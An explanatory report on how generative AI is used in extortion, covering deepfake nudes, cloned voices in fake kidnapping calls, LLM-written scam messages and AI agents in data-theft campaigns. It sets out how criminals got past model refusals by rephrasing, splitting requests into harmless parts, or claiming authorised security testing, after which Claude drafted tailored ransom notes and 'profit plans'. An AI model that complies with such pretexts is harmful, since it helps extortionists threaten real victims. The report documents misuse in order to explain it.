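A faked proof-of-life photo stops working once the family learns that the relative is safe. A fake nude might seem even weaker as leverage, since the victim knows from the start that it is false. A 16-year-old girl surveyed for Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) thought so, provided that everyone else also knew it was fake: "It's not actually you, so there's no pressure." If fakes become common enough, people may stop believing any nude picture they are sent, which would weaken the threat further. Victims of real leaks could then claim that theirs were fake.

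The extorter is threatening to deceive other people, and the victim can't prevent that by knowing the image is fake. About one in six people Thorn surveyed thought that fake nudes did no harm to the person shown, or that it depended on the situation. But when Thorn asked this group what would make them more likely to see harm, the most common answer, at 40 per cent, was viewers believing that the picture was real.

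Viewers do mistake fabricated images for real ones. *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) also draws on the Australian interviews. One woman said someone had set up an account in her name on a subscription site and filled it with fake images. A manager at her workplace followed the account, and when she explained that it was fake, he said he had thought it was her side job. Another woman said her former partner sent her fake images, insisted that they showed her, and told her nobody else would know whether they were real. Several victims dreaded having to prove that the images were fake, which they could hardly do by producing a real picture for comparison.

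The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of AI risks by an international group of experts, notes that identifying intimate content as AI-generated does not necessarily prevent the harm. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (Sultana, Saha and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 15 women, found that people blame and shun women over sexual deepfakes even when they know the content is fake. One participant said that police ask such women why they had put photos online. A 23-year-old was pressured to resign from every student organisation she belonged to after fellow students circulated explicit pictures with her face in them, and her mother told her to give up her studies.

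Nobody was extorting that student, and interviews with 15 women can't show how common such reactions are. But the interviews suggest that the same picture gives an extortionist much more leverage in some places than in others. One of the Bangladeshi women said that a viral fake damages a girl far more than a boy, because people would excuse the boy, so a fake is probably a stronger threat to a woman's reputation there than to a man's. Boys are, however, the main targets of financial sextortion, and the death in Kentucky is a reason not to assume that fakes frighten them less.

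I think the sceptics are right about fakes that everybody has already dismissed, but extorters make their money before that can happen. The threat is strongest while the victim is alone with it. Thorn's *Will I be Believed?* (2024) argues that fakes make it harder for children to speak up, because they fear their parents won't believe their denial. A later Thorn survey is consistent with this, though it measured what people did, not why. In that survey, 62 per cent of young people who had not been the target of a fake nude expected to tell a parent or other trusted adult if they were, while 34 per cent of the 82 who had been targets did so.

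### What fakes do to victims

The threat alone can do lasting damage. In Flynn and colleagues' interviews, one woman described severe anxiety from the constant possibility that someone would share a picture, and another said that not knowing whether anyone had seen it "kills you as much as the image that goes out". Victims reported depression, heavy drinking and shame. Some left social media or stopped posting photos publicly. One worried about what an employer's background check might find, and a woman who worked with children in a small community feared for her job.

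These accounts are detailed, but the sample is small. A recruitment company found the 15 victims, all adults in Australia, in June 2024, and most had suffered something other than a demand for money. The interviews show what the harm can look like, but not how often it is this bad or whether a fake hurts less than a real picture. Thorn's figure that 84 per cent of young people think fake nudes harm the person shown comes from an opinion poll, and fewer than half of those asked had heard the term "deepfake nudes" before.

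Firmer figures exist only for sextortion as a whole, not separately for cases involving fabricated images. Thorn's *The state of sextortion in 2025* (2025) reports that one in seven young victims harmed themselves as a result, as did 28 per cent of LGBTQ+ victims. The IWF, which hears from children directly, says that girls who reported AI-made nudes were terrified that the extorter would send the images to their parents or friends.

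Three of the 15 Australian victims tried to report the extortion to the police, who took no action. The police advised one of them to change her phone number and told another to delete the photo, which would have destroyed her evidence without removing the extorter's copy.

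## Cloned voices in ransom and emergency calls

In a virtual kidnapping call, a burst of crying in what sounds like a daughter's voice takes the place of a faked proof-of-life photo. The family has less chance to check the voice than a photo, because it is gone in seconds and people recognise their relatives by ear without stopping to think. Emergency calls also imitate a relative's voice, but in these a grandson has supposedly crashed a car or landed in jail and needs money at once. Those calls are fraud rather than extortion, since the grandparent pays to help him and nobody makes a threat. Researchers and reporters seldom separate the two, so evidence about one often has to be used for both.

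### How voice cloning works

Cloning starts with a recording of the person, which a program called a speaker encoder converts into a list of numbers. The list describes how the voice sounds and leaves out what the person said. Voices that sound alike get similar lists. The encoder used in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) produces 192 numbers per clip.

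A speech generator, which has learned how speech works from other people's recordings, uses the list and a typed sentence to work out how that sentence would sound in that voice. A program called a vocoder then turns the result into sound. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes this design and a related one, voice conversion, which starts from someone else's speech instead of a typed sentence and changes the voice while keeping the words.

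A recording used to clone a voice can be short because it only has to supply what is distinctive about the speaker. Estimates of the minimum length vary. The popular figure of three seconds comes from the security company McAfee, which reported an 85 per cent match to the original speaker. An 85 per cent match does not mean that the clone would fool 85 per cent of relatives. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, a Fortune article (Arshad, 2026), repeats the three-second figure.

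The listening studies are a better guide to how much audio a clone needs. Barrington and her co-authors cloned each of 220 speakers from two spoken prompts, probably about ten seconds in total, with a commercial service that cost as little as $5 a month. Tang and Groh (2026) used clips averaging about 12 seconds in *VIPBench*. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) collected an hour of audio for each newsreader they cloned in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, and note that ElevenLabs, a large voice-cloning company, suggests at least 30 minutes. A single public video is therefore enough for a recognisable clone, though probably not for the best one.

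Synthetic voices also work in live calls. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier research system that combined a language model, a speech generator and a phone line, and that got people to reveal sensitive information in controlled tests. Criminals have also faked voices and faces live, according to *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media. A virtual kidnapper doesn't need to generate a voice live, because the supposed hostage says only a sentence or two, and the caller can prepare the clip beforehand and play it.

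### How the call runs

Deborah Del Mastro, of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number one morning in May 2026. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. According to Arshad, the man then played what sounded like the daughter in a panic, apologising and telling her mother she loved her, and the voice cut off.

The man took over and told her not to speak, asked whether anybody was with her, and ordered her to get dressed and leave the house. She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. Eventually she heard that her daughter would be at a grocery store. When nobody was there, she called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

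The familiar voice is used only to make the mother believe the stranger. She hears it once, briefly, and has no chance to ask it anything. The other five hours serve mainly to stop her from making the phone call that would end the scheme. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, reports that callers frequently tell families not to hang up or contact the police.

*Sob sob, Mom, a drunk person hit me* (Bae, 2026) describes repeated South Korean cases in which callers used AI to manipulate the sound of crying so that parents would think their child had been abducted. The Tennessee Bureau of Investigation warns that a caller can also fake the number so that the relative's name appears on the screen, according to ThreatRoundup's *Your Relative’s Voice, Their Number, and a Fake Kidnapping* (2026).

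### Why a short, imperfect clip can be enough

A short ransom call hides most of the signs that a voice is cloned. Barrington and her co-authors found that people judged more accurately whether a voice was real when the clip was longer and the speech was unscripted. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking, but a parent can't do this when the supposed hostage sobs for five seconds and then leaves the line.

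Phone lines also make a cloned voice harder to recognize as fake. A traditional line carries only frequencies between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz, which removes some of the detail in a voice. Real relatives also sound unlike themselves on a bad line, and most parents have rarely heard an adult child scream, so they have little to compare the clip with.

*A barrier or a booster?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Mandarin speakers recognised emotions less accurately and more slowly in AI voices than in human ones. This could in principle make cloned crying a weak point for the extorter, but a parent on a ransom call doesn't have to work out the emotion, because the caller has just explained why the child is crying.

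It is less certain that stress makes people worse at spotting a clone. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a light memory task while they listened to real and cloned newsreaders, and the task did not generally make them less accurate. In a second experiment, participants were more accurate when they also watched loosely related news footage. Neither distraction resembles the fear of losing a child, and ethics boards would not allow an experiment that caused such fear.

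Stress probably matters more for how people act on their doubts. Unlike a listener in an experiment, who only has to say whether a voice is real, a parent has to decide whether to risk ignoring a real call. A mother who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the hostage is her daughter may well send $5,400 anyway. The Conversation made a similar point in 2023, that hanging up on a voice just like your child's takes a lot of confidence in your own judgement.

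### What listeners can tell

The listening experiments test whether people can tell if two clips come from the same person, and if a single clip is human or AI-made. The first task is closer to that of a parent on a ransom call, who has to judge whether the voice is their child's.

In the 2025 study by Barrington and colleagues, 304 people heard pairs of clips in which the speakers said different things, and judged whether each pair came from one person. Nobody told them that some voices were clones. In 2026, Tang and Groh asked 1,290 people the same question, using recordings of 100 American public figures and clones from a newer commercial system. The table gives the share of pairs that listeners judged to be one person.

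| What listeners compared | Barrington and colleagues, typical (median) listener | Tang and Groh, all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two real clips of the same person | 100% | 69% |
| A real clip and a clone of the same person | 83% | 59% |
| Real clips of two similar people | 11% | 26% |

In both studies, the clones scored roughly 85 per cent as high as recordings of the genuine voice. They scored lower in the second study, but that test was harder. Tang and Groh took their real recordings from different interviews and podcasts, and listeners failed to match even those 31 per cent of the time.

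Results for individual voices varied a lot around these averages. For 26 per cent of Tang and Groh's clone pairs, most listeners said they were hearing two different people. An extorter who doesn't know the victim's daughter may be unable to tell whether his clone of her voice is any good.

People do only a little better than guessing when asked whether a voice is real or cloned. In one half of the 2025 study, 300 people heard single clips and correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), Müller and Choong used an online game to test 1,768 players on fakes from 138 speech systems. Players identified 71 per cent of all fakes but only 61 per cent of those from commercial systems, almost the same as in the 2025 study. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a review that found an average accuracy of 62 per cent for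 audio, based on only eight estimates.

Müller and Choong also compared their results with those of a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on fakes had barely changed, but accuracy on real speech had dropped from 73 to 64 per cent. The players had volunteered and knew they were looking for fakes, so the drop may not carry over to ordinary calls. If it does, a mother may hang up on her child who has borrowed a stranger's phone after a real accident.

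Bhatti and her co-authors wrote scripts for the opening of typical scam calls and asked 22 people to judge whether recordings of the scripts were human or AI. The listeners were right only 37.5 per cent of the time, which is below chance, and took most of the AI clips for human and most of the human clips for AI. However, the study used only two human speakers and two AI voices. The AI voices did not imitate specific people, and the scripts concerned banks, taxes and prizes.

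None of these studies tested parents. Tang and Groh's listeners failed to name the person in the first clip in 78 per cent of trials, and people are generally better at recognising voices they know well. A mother would therefore probably reject a bad clone of her daughter more often than a stranger would. But knowing the voice is not a reliable defence. Gohsen and colleagues mention a study that cloned a university professor's voice, in which people familiar with the professor correctly recognised the clone only 37 per cent of the time.

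*It Really Worked!*, from the German research centre CISPA, is the experiment that most closely resembles the crime. It simulated scam calls with seven pairs of relatives or friends, using a cloned familiar voice and a number that the recipient trusted. The title suggests that some participants found the calls convincing, but a study of 14 people can't establish how often such calls succeed.

### How strong the evidence of real use is

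In most of the well-known cases, the evidence is the victim's account of what they heard. In June 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, of Scottsdale, Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee about a call she had answered while her daughter was away for a skiing race. According to Courthouse News, she heard a voice exactly like her daughter's. A man then threatened to harm the girl unless he received $50,000, according to The Independent's *Mother testifies about fearing her daughter was kidnapped after AI voice scam*.

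Her account is good evidence that such a call happened and that the voice convinced her, but much weaker evidence of how the callers produced the voice. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official page for its hearing *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023) nevertheless lists her as the victim of an "AI Deepfake Kidnapping / Extortion Scam". Similarly, the Martinez story rests on Del Mastro's recognition of her daughter's voice, but OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records the cloning as fact.

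These calls worked before voice cloning existed, so a convincing voice is not enough to infer a clone. ThreatRoundup cites the FBI as saying that virtual kidnapping is at least two decades old. In the older method, an accomplice screamed or sobbed on the phone, and the frightened parent took the voice for their child's. Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, said in his 2023 *Testimony before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* that scammers had used his son's voice in a call in February 2020. Cloning from short clips was possible by then but still crude, so the voice is at least as likely to have been an actor's.

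Judging roughly from the table above, a parent's certainty that they heard their child is weak evidence that the voice was cloned. Suppose, for illustration, that gangs make ten calls with an actor for every one with a clone. On Tang and Groh's figures, somebody of the right age, sex and accent passes for the relative 26 per cent of the time, and a clone 59 per cent. About four in five of the convinced parents would then have heard an actor, and on the 2025 figures more than half would have. Strangers hearing calm speech are a poor substitute for frightened parents, but a sincere witness could easily be wrong.

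In 2023, Jonathan Anderson, a cybersecurity expert interviewed by AARP, the American organisation for older people, spoke cautiously of Canadians who "at least claim" to have heard a cloned voice.

Police in Florida say that scammers cloned the voice of an Osceola County law officer and left a resident a voicemail, one of a series of calls about supposed arrest warrants. A voicemail is better evidence than a memory of a call because investigators can compare the recording with the officer's real voice. However, Cole reports only the police's statement and no forensic test.

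South Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Supervisory Service (2026), had the National Forensic Service compare 3,959 recordings of scam calls that people had reported in 2024. The regulator published the voices of seven scammers who each appeared in at least ten reports. The comparison looked for repeat callers rather than synthetic voices, but a collection like this could be used to estimate how often scammers clone voices.

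Even then the answer may be unclear. In a South Korean celebrity dispute with no ransom involved, police said a voice file was AI-made after the same forensic service had reportedly been unable to tell, according to The Korea Times' *Voice file, messages involving actor Kim Soo-hyun, Kim Sae-ron manipulated by AI* (2026). Automatic detectors do better than people. The detector in Müller and Choong's study was right 94.5 per cent of the time, but only about 84 per cent on two newer families of speech generator. A few seconds of sobbing over a phone line would be harder still to classify.

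Official warnings don't show how common cloned voices are in ransom calls. The FBI notice of December 2025 on virtual kidnapping does not mention them. KIRO 7's later account of an FBI warning mentions cloning but gives no number of cases. It is very likely that some ransom callers use clones, since the tools are cheap and the calls are easy to make, but the share who do is unknown.

### Calls that impersonate executives

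The largest reported losses to cloned voices come from fraud rather than extortion. A caller poses as a company's chief executive or lawyer and tells an employee to transfer money, and the employee complies because the payment seems legitimate, not because of a threat. These cases still show what criminals can do with the technology. In November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three men over an alleged $129 million scheme that mimicked executives' voices, and sometimes their faces, during calls, according to IBTimes UK's *Three Men Indicted Over Alleged $129 Million AI Fraud* (2026). In February, according to Cole, a private bank transferred $108 million after scammers cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner.

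Those sums justify much more preparation than a $5,400 ransom does. An impostor who has to hold a conversation with a colleague also needs a better clone than a kidnapper who plays one sob. Executives are easier to clone well because many have hours of clear speech online in interviews and conference talks, while the daughter in a ransom call may have posted nothing longer than a holiday video.

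## Written threats, false personas and tailored ransom notes

Apart from ransom calls that use cloned voices, most extortion happens in writing, in chats that may run for weeks before anybody makes a threat and in notes that a company's managers read with their lawyers. A language model can write both. Victims can rarely tell whether a model wrote a message, so most of the evidence comes from criminals' user accounts with AI companies and from people who have worked inside scam operations.

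### What a language model adds

The most detailed inside account is *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in South-East Asian scam compounds or for the syndicates behind them. They included 115 low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors. The compounds specialise in romance-baiting, in which a scammer courts somebody online for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. This is fraud rather than extortion, but financial sextortion begins in much the same way.

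The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers asked it to polish the tone of rough drafts, translate messages, or suggest what to say next based on a victim's chat history.

Translation is the most common use. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that most scammers' requests to ChatGPT were fairly simple tasks of this kind. Translation lets a worker who reads only Chinese write to somebody in Portuguese, and it removes the clumsy grammar that used to warn people off.

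Keeping up a persona is harder, because each message has to be consistent with the earlier ones. One survivor told Gressel and colleagues that she had played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, a trade chosen because most men would not ask about the details. A model given a written biography and the earlier messages can stay in character even when a different scammer takes over the chat. OpenAI described one Cambodian operation that used ChatGPT to invent biographies for fake investment experts and then write in their voices. Another ran group chats in which half a dozen accounts seemed to discuss their investments, but the scammers had prepared the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block.

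Models can also hold many conversations at once. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to run the characters on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April, over 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Sending that many by hand would have taken more than 90 people, each typing a message every 20 seconds for ten hours a day. The studio still hired about one person for every three AI personas, for live video calls and other tasks that Claude could not do. Users paid for coins to keep chatting. Anthropic mentions no threats, so this was fraud rather than extortion.

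Tailoring pressure to a victim depends on records as much as on writing. The fake dating agency in Indonesia, described earlier, had ChatGPT produce daily reports that listed each target with a "kill" value, the scammers' estimate of how much to demand at the end. The part of one report that OpenAI reproduced also showed each victim's status and the staff assigned to them. Similar records would save a sextorter some haggling, since demanding too much may yield nothing and demanding too little means having to ask again.

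### The Cambodian network and its invented fines

OpenAI divides a scammer's messages into the ping (making contact), the zing (stirring up emotion) and the sting (taking the money). The network it banned in 2026, very probably based around the Cambodian border city of Poipet, used ChatGPT for all three.

For the ping, members generated and translated messages for WhatsApp and Telegram, wrote social media posts, and researched dating profiles to make their invented characters more believable. The zing varied with the scheme. Members told people who seemed interested in investing about guaranteed returns, and sent romantic messages to lonely people. They also told targets to keep the conversations secret. For the sting, they told people to make deposits, pay activation fees or settle fines, and then send a screenshot of the transfer as proof.

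The fines were part of the network's extortion, in which members posed as police and accused people of serious crimes. The network also made images of forged documents, including legal notices and passports. Forged notices help because few people know what a real one looks like, and a frightened person will probably look more closely at the letterhead than at the legal argument.

OpenAI does not say how many targets the fake police contacted. Its estimate of hundreds covers every scheme the network ran. The conversations it saw mention individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but it is unclear which scheme took the money. The case is good evidence that criminals use a chatbot for this kind of extortion, but it doesn't show how much they make from it.

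Some of the people typing may have been under threat themselves. The accounts held records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and attempts to escape.

### Where deception turns into a threat

The network lied in all its schemes, but only the fake police were extorting people, because they made victims expect to be arrested. As in a virtual kidnapping, victims feared a threat that the scammers had invented. People who ignored an expiring casino bonus expected only to miss out on a prize.

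Some demands fall between fraud and extortion. Near the end of the Indonesian scheme, the scammers invented charges called "compensation settlements" or "verification deposits". OpenAI shows a letter that tells a victim to pay to correct a data error and promises a bonus. Victims may pay because they hope to recover their earlier payments, because the word "settlement" frightens them, or for both reasons.

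In sextortion, the extorter switches abruptly from a false persona to threats. A language model probably helps most before the switch, when an unconvincing message could still put the target off. Once the extorter has the picture, a badly spelled threat will frighten a 15-year-old about as much as a well-written one.

Good writing also helps criminals keep a victim isolated afterwards. Another Cambodian operation in the same OpenAI report posed as lawyers who could recover money for fraud victims, and used ChatGPT to write bogus confidentiality agreements that discouraged people from seeking outside help. OpenAI reports no threats of exposure or violence in that scheme, but the agreements serve the same purpose as a kidnapper's order to stay on the line.

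### A message-writing service for scammers

Criminals can use the models through tools that other people have built, without learning to use them directly. In August 2025, Anthropic described a bot on the messaging app Telegram with more than 10,000 monthly users, marketed to people running romance scams. It let them use several companies' models through simple commands. The operator advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning the most emotionally intelligent one, and used other models to generate images for the scammers' profiles. Users could ask for replies suited to different stages of a scam, in the languages of targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. In one screenshot, a user asks for a compliment to send to a potential victim.

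The 10,000 figure counts the bot's users. Nobody outside the operation knows how many of them went on to cheat anyone, or how many people each one wrote to. Still, a service of that size suggests that scammers found the messages useful.

### Whether models win trust better than people do

Gressel and colleagues also ran the closest published test of whether a model could replace the workers in the compounds. The researchers told volunteers they would chat on WhatsApp with two people for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person trained for six hours in scammers' methods. The other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both since superseded. It had a detailed life story, made deliberate typing errors and paused before replying. Both partners kept the conversation friendly, not romantic. On the seventh day, each asked the volunteer to install a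 harmless app that stood in for the fake investment platform.

Of the 22 people who finished, ten (46 per cent) installed the program's app and four (18 per cent) installed the human's. The volunteers also reported more trust in the program on the combined score (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap) and sent it most of their messages. When it forgot somebody's name, the volunteer accepted its excuse about being forgetful. Most of those who briefly suspected an AI talked themselves out of it, but 20 of the 22 correctly identified the program once the researchers revealed that one partner was artificial.

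The evidence for a gap in installations is weaker than the percentages suggest. Ten people installed the app the program recommended and four installed the one the human recommended, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many installed both. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the program's, chance would produce a gap this lopsided about 3 per cent of the time. If none of them did, it would do so about 18 per cent of the time. The apps also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game and the program a productivity tool, and some people may have preferred one to the other.

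The comparison with real scammers is weaker still. The human partners were university staff who chatted as part of their job, without months of practice or a boss threatening to punish them. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably do better. They also required the volunteers to keep talking, whereas a real target can stop replying at any time. The sample came mainly from a university, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The experiment does show that a model can keep up a friendship for a week without most people seeing through it.

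Two other studies differ slightly on whether models are more persuasive than people. In *ScamAgents* (2025), five raters read transcripts of 50 scam calls scripted by a model and 50 real ones, and rated the model's slightly less plausible and persuasive. Because the raters read transcripts rather than receiving calls, their scores are weak evidence of how many people would have paid. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models persuaded people more successfully than human participants did. The models' success depended more than the humans' on having given good advice earlier, perhaps because people expect a machine to behave consistently. An extorter wouldn't benefit from that expectation if the victim thought a person was writing.

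All three studies are about winning trust or belief. None measured what happens when a model makes a threat, and an experiment that blackmailed volunteers would be hard to justify. The evidence supports the claim that models can do the work of winning a victim's trust, which is most of the labour in many schemes. It is unknown whether they are better than people at making threats.

The syndicates still rely on people to extract the money. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior staff take over once a target trusts the persona, because one mistake at that stage can waste weeks of work.

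### Ransom notes written from stolen files

A company whose files have been stolen faces much the same threat as a teenager who has been coaxed into sending a picture. In the case Anthropic labels GTG-2002, described briefly earlier, what seems to have been a single criminal used Claude Code to break in, copy data and prepare the demands. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's term for people who abuse its models.

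The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened only to publish the data Claude had copied, and did not lock any computers. The data included patient records, bank details, social security numbers and a defence contractor's export-controlled documents.

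After the theft, Claude sorted the stolen records by what could be sold or used as a threat, and read the financial data to work out what each victim might pay. It then wrote each victim a ransom note that included the organisation's actual financial figures, its number of employees and threats based on the regulations that applied to its industry. The notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that grew if the victim delayed. Demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, and a few were higher.

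Real figures in a ransom note prove that the extorter has the victim's files, so the victim can't dismiss the message as a bluff. They also make the sum demanded look calculated. Hospital managers who know that a leak could bring a fine and lawsuits can compare the demand with those costs and may decide that paying is cheaper.

Claude also drew up what Anthropic calls "profit plans", which listed ways to make money from each theft, such as demanding a ransom from the organisation, selling the data to other criminals, or going after the people named in the files. In Anthropic's reconstructed example, the options include threatening major donors one by one. Such plans could turn data extortion into extortion of individuals on a large scale, since a breach at one clinic can expose thousands of patients. Anthropic does not report that the criminal went after individuals in this way.

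Nor does it report whether any of the 17 paid, so the demands show only what the criminal hoped for.

### The cases of 2026

Anthropic found several groups of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, each with its own tools, that had used Claude to search for stolen passwords, get into companies' systems and copy customer databases. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company into paying. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

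Another affiliate concentrated on companies that run software for other companies. One such breach gave access to data from about 200 customer organisations, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Such a breach also gives the extorter a second source of pressure, because the software company has to worry about its customers as well as its own secrets. Extorters can also make threats that don't involve data. At an energy company, the intruders claimed they could control the current in car chargers in customers' homes.

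ShinyHunters as a whole extorted more than $70 million in 2026 by mid-October, according to an FBI figure in *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* (Krebs, 2026). *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches* (Ticong, 2026) gives the number of breaches. If the two figures cover the same period, the average is about half a million dollars per breach, and more per victim that paid. The group has claimed major thefts since 2019, so it did not need Claude to get started, and the FBI does not say how much of the 2026 extortion involved AI.

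The same Anthropic report describes a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, who had specialised in hotel booking and financial technology companies. After taking about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, the criminal sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, either as a ransom or by selling the data on criminal forums. That is at least three times the usual upper limit in the GTG-2002 case, though a single asking price is weak evidence of what anyone would have paid. The criminal later began targeting AI companies and used stolen API keys to run further attacks.

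In *Ransomware's new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims* (Snape, 2026), the law firm Kennedys, which advises victims, described AI-generated reports that established ransomware groups send to their victims. The reports set out which data the group holds and what legal trouble will follow. One such report cited the maximum penalties that regulators could impose, without accounting for the kind of data involved or the mitigating factors that regulators normally weigh.

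Kennedys' lawyers warned that some reports of this kind could be based on assumptions about what such a company would ordinarily hold rather than on the stolen files. A model can produce such assumptions in minutes. Extorters can therefore use AI to exaggerate a real theft as well as to exploit it. Managers may take the report at face value in the first days, before their own investigators know what was stolen, and pay or send alarming letters to customers too early. But the reports can also help the victim, because a mention of a particular folder shows the investigators where to look. By July 2026, Kennedys had seen these reports for only a couple of months and did not consider them widespread.

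Some gangs say they no longer use commercial models for this work. Samusenko (2026), in the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, relays an account by the security company Positive Technologies of a gang called TITAN. The gang claims that its own AI system reads up to 700 gigabytes of stolen documents in under an hour, picks out the most embarrassing ones and any signs of tax evasion, and calculates the most the victim can pay. This rests on the gang's word, and the gang has a reason to exaggerate, because a reputation for knowing everything helps it extort money. Leaked chats from another gang, The Gentlemen, are better evidence of intent, since its members were discussing the same idea among themselves. If such systems work as claimed, the companies that make commercial models will see none of this work.

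### Old schemes done faster, or one person doing a team's work

OpenAI believes criminals have added AI to what they already did. *Scam operations* says that every scam operation OpenAI banned in 2025 used AI mainly to save effort and reach more people, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) makes the same point about hackers and propagandists. OpenAI's February 2026 report adds that AI-generated content did not seem to decide whether an operation succeeded. For the fake dating agency, targeted advertising appears to have mattered more.

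Anthropic concluded from GTG-2002 that a single operator can now have the impact of a whole criminal team. Its 2026 cases fit this conclusion, with breaches that took two or three hours and individuals who handled dozens of victims at once.

These readings conflict less than they seem to, because the two companies are mostly looking at different kinds of labour. Anthropic also says that the attacks in its 2026 report were familiar but that their economics had changed. Compound workers who write flattering messages cost a syndicate very little, and insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model through an API. Replacing them saves little until model prices fall or the police raid the compound. People who can break into a hospital and read its accounts are scarce and expensive, so a model that does their job passably changes much more.

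Generative AI can make existing extortion techniques cheap enough to use on victims whom extorters used to leave alone. An attack is profitable if the chance of payment times the ransom exceeds the cost of the attack. Suppose, for illustration, that one victim in ten pays. If each attack takes $50,000 of skilled work, the extorter needs ransoms above $500,000 to profit. If a model cuts the cost to $5,000, ransoms above $50,000 are enough, and a dental practice or a small charity becomes worth attacking.

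The criminal in the GTG-2002 case may not have worked alone, since partners may have negotiated or laundered the money out of Anthropic's sight. Anthropic says that people still choose the targets, decide how to make money from them and review the results. Other investigators also describe attacks involving both people and AI. CNN Indonesia's *Minim Tangan Manusia, Ransomware AI Bisa Serang Korban Sendiri* (2026) covers an attack that the security company Sysdig considers the first ransomware run by AI, in which people were involved only in the preparation. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes an attack that a person and an AI agent carried out together.

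Negotiations with victims seem not to have kept pace with break-ins. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*, relaying a December 2026 Reuters report, describes an American company that contacted its extorters to give in and received the reply quoted in the title. This is one anecdote, and making a frightened victim wait is also an old bargaining tactic. But it is what one would expect if models had sped up the break-ins while people still handled the negotiations.

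ShinyHunters also still needs more than one person. Sources close to the investigation told Krebs that an executive at a ransom negotiation firm, which victims hire to bargain for them, helped the group run the website it used to pressure victims. The group also depends on people the police can find. Greig (2026), in *FBI touts another ShinyHunters arrest in response to data breach*, describes at least three arrests in about two weeks.

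### Which cases the companies publish

Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The cases therefore show what a determined criminal can do with a model, but not how many criminals do it. A company is also more likely to write up an operation it understood and stopped than one it noticed late. This selection may make AI-assisted extortion look more skilled than it usually is.

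It also leaves out most extortion victims. None of the cases above is sextortion, although the FBI receives far more reports of sextortion than of ransomware. Sextorters may rarely use the large commercial models, or companies may report what they find to NCMEC and the police without publishing it. The simplest explanation may be that there is little to notice. A sextorter might use a chatbot only to translate a few dozen compliments and a question about someone's school, which would look much like ordinary flirting.

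## What text model providers can see in prompts and accounts

To identify a sextorter who asks a model to translate compliments, a provider needs more context than the request itself. OpenAI puts such requests in a "gray zone" because translating a text, fixing code or building a website can be innocent or part of a crime, depending on who is asking and why. Providers therefore run several checks, from the model's own refusal to review by human investigators, and the later checks use more context. The published results mostly concern hacking and fraud, so any account of what the same checks could do against sextortion is largely inference.

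### Refusals and classifiers

The model itself is the earliest check. It is trained to decline requests that it recognises as harmful, which for Claude include help with illegal activities and fraudulent content, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). It can judge only the current conversation and any standing instructions from the app's developer, so it can catch somebody who asks for a blackmail message to a named person, but not an extortionist who wants a friendly question about football translated into Portuguese.

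People often try again after a model refuses a request. When OpenAI's models refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests, the developer asked instead for components that looked harmless, and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI banned the developer. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude declined to produce a weekly report on suppressing dissent, but Anthropic acknowledges that after some rephrasing the model wrote guidance naming ten private citizens to target. The criminal in the GTG-2002 data extortion case presented the break-ins as authorised security testing, and Claude went on to write the ransom notes.

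Anthropic runs several classifiers alongside a conversation, each a version of Claude that checks for one kind of misuse. Its classifiers for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons check both the user's request and the model's reply. Checking both would also be useful against extortion, since a vague request for a "firm letter" can produce an explicit threat. When a classifier flags something, the company can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. A pattern of violations can lead to a warning or a ban.

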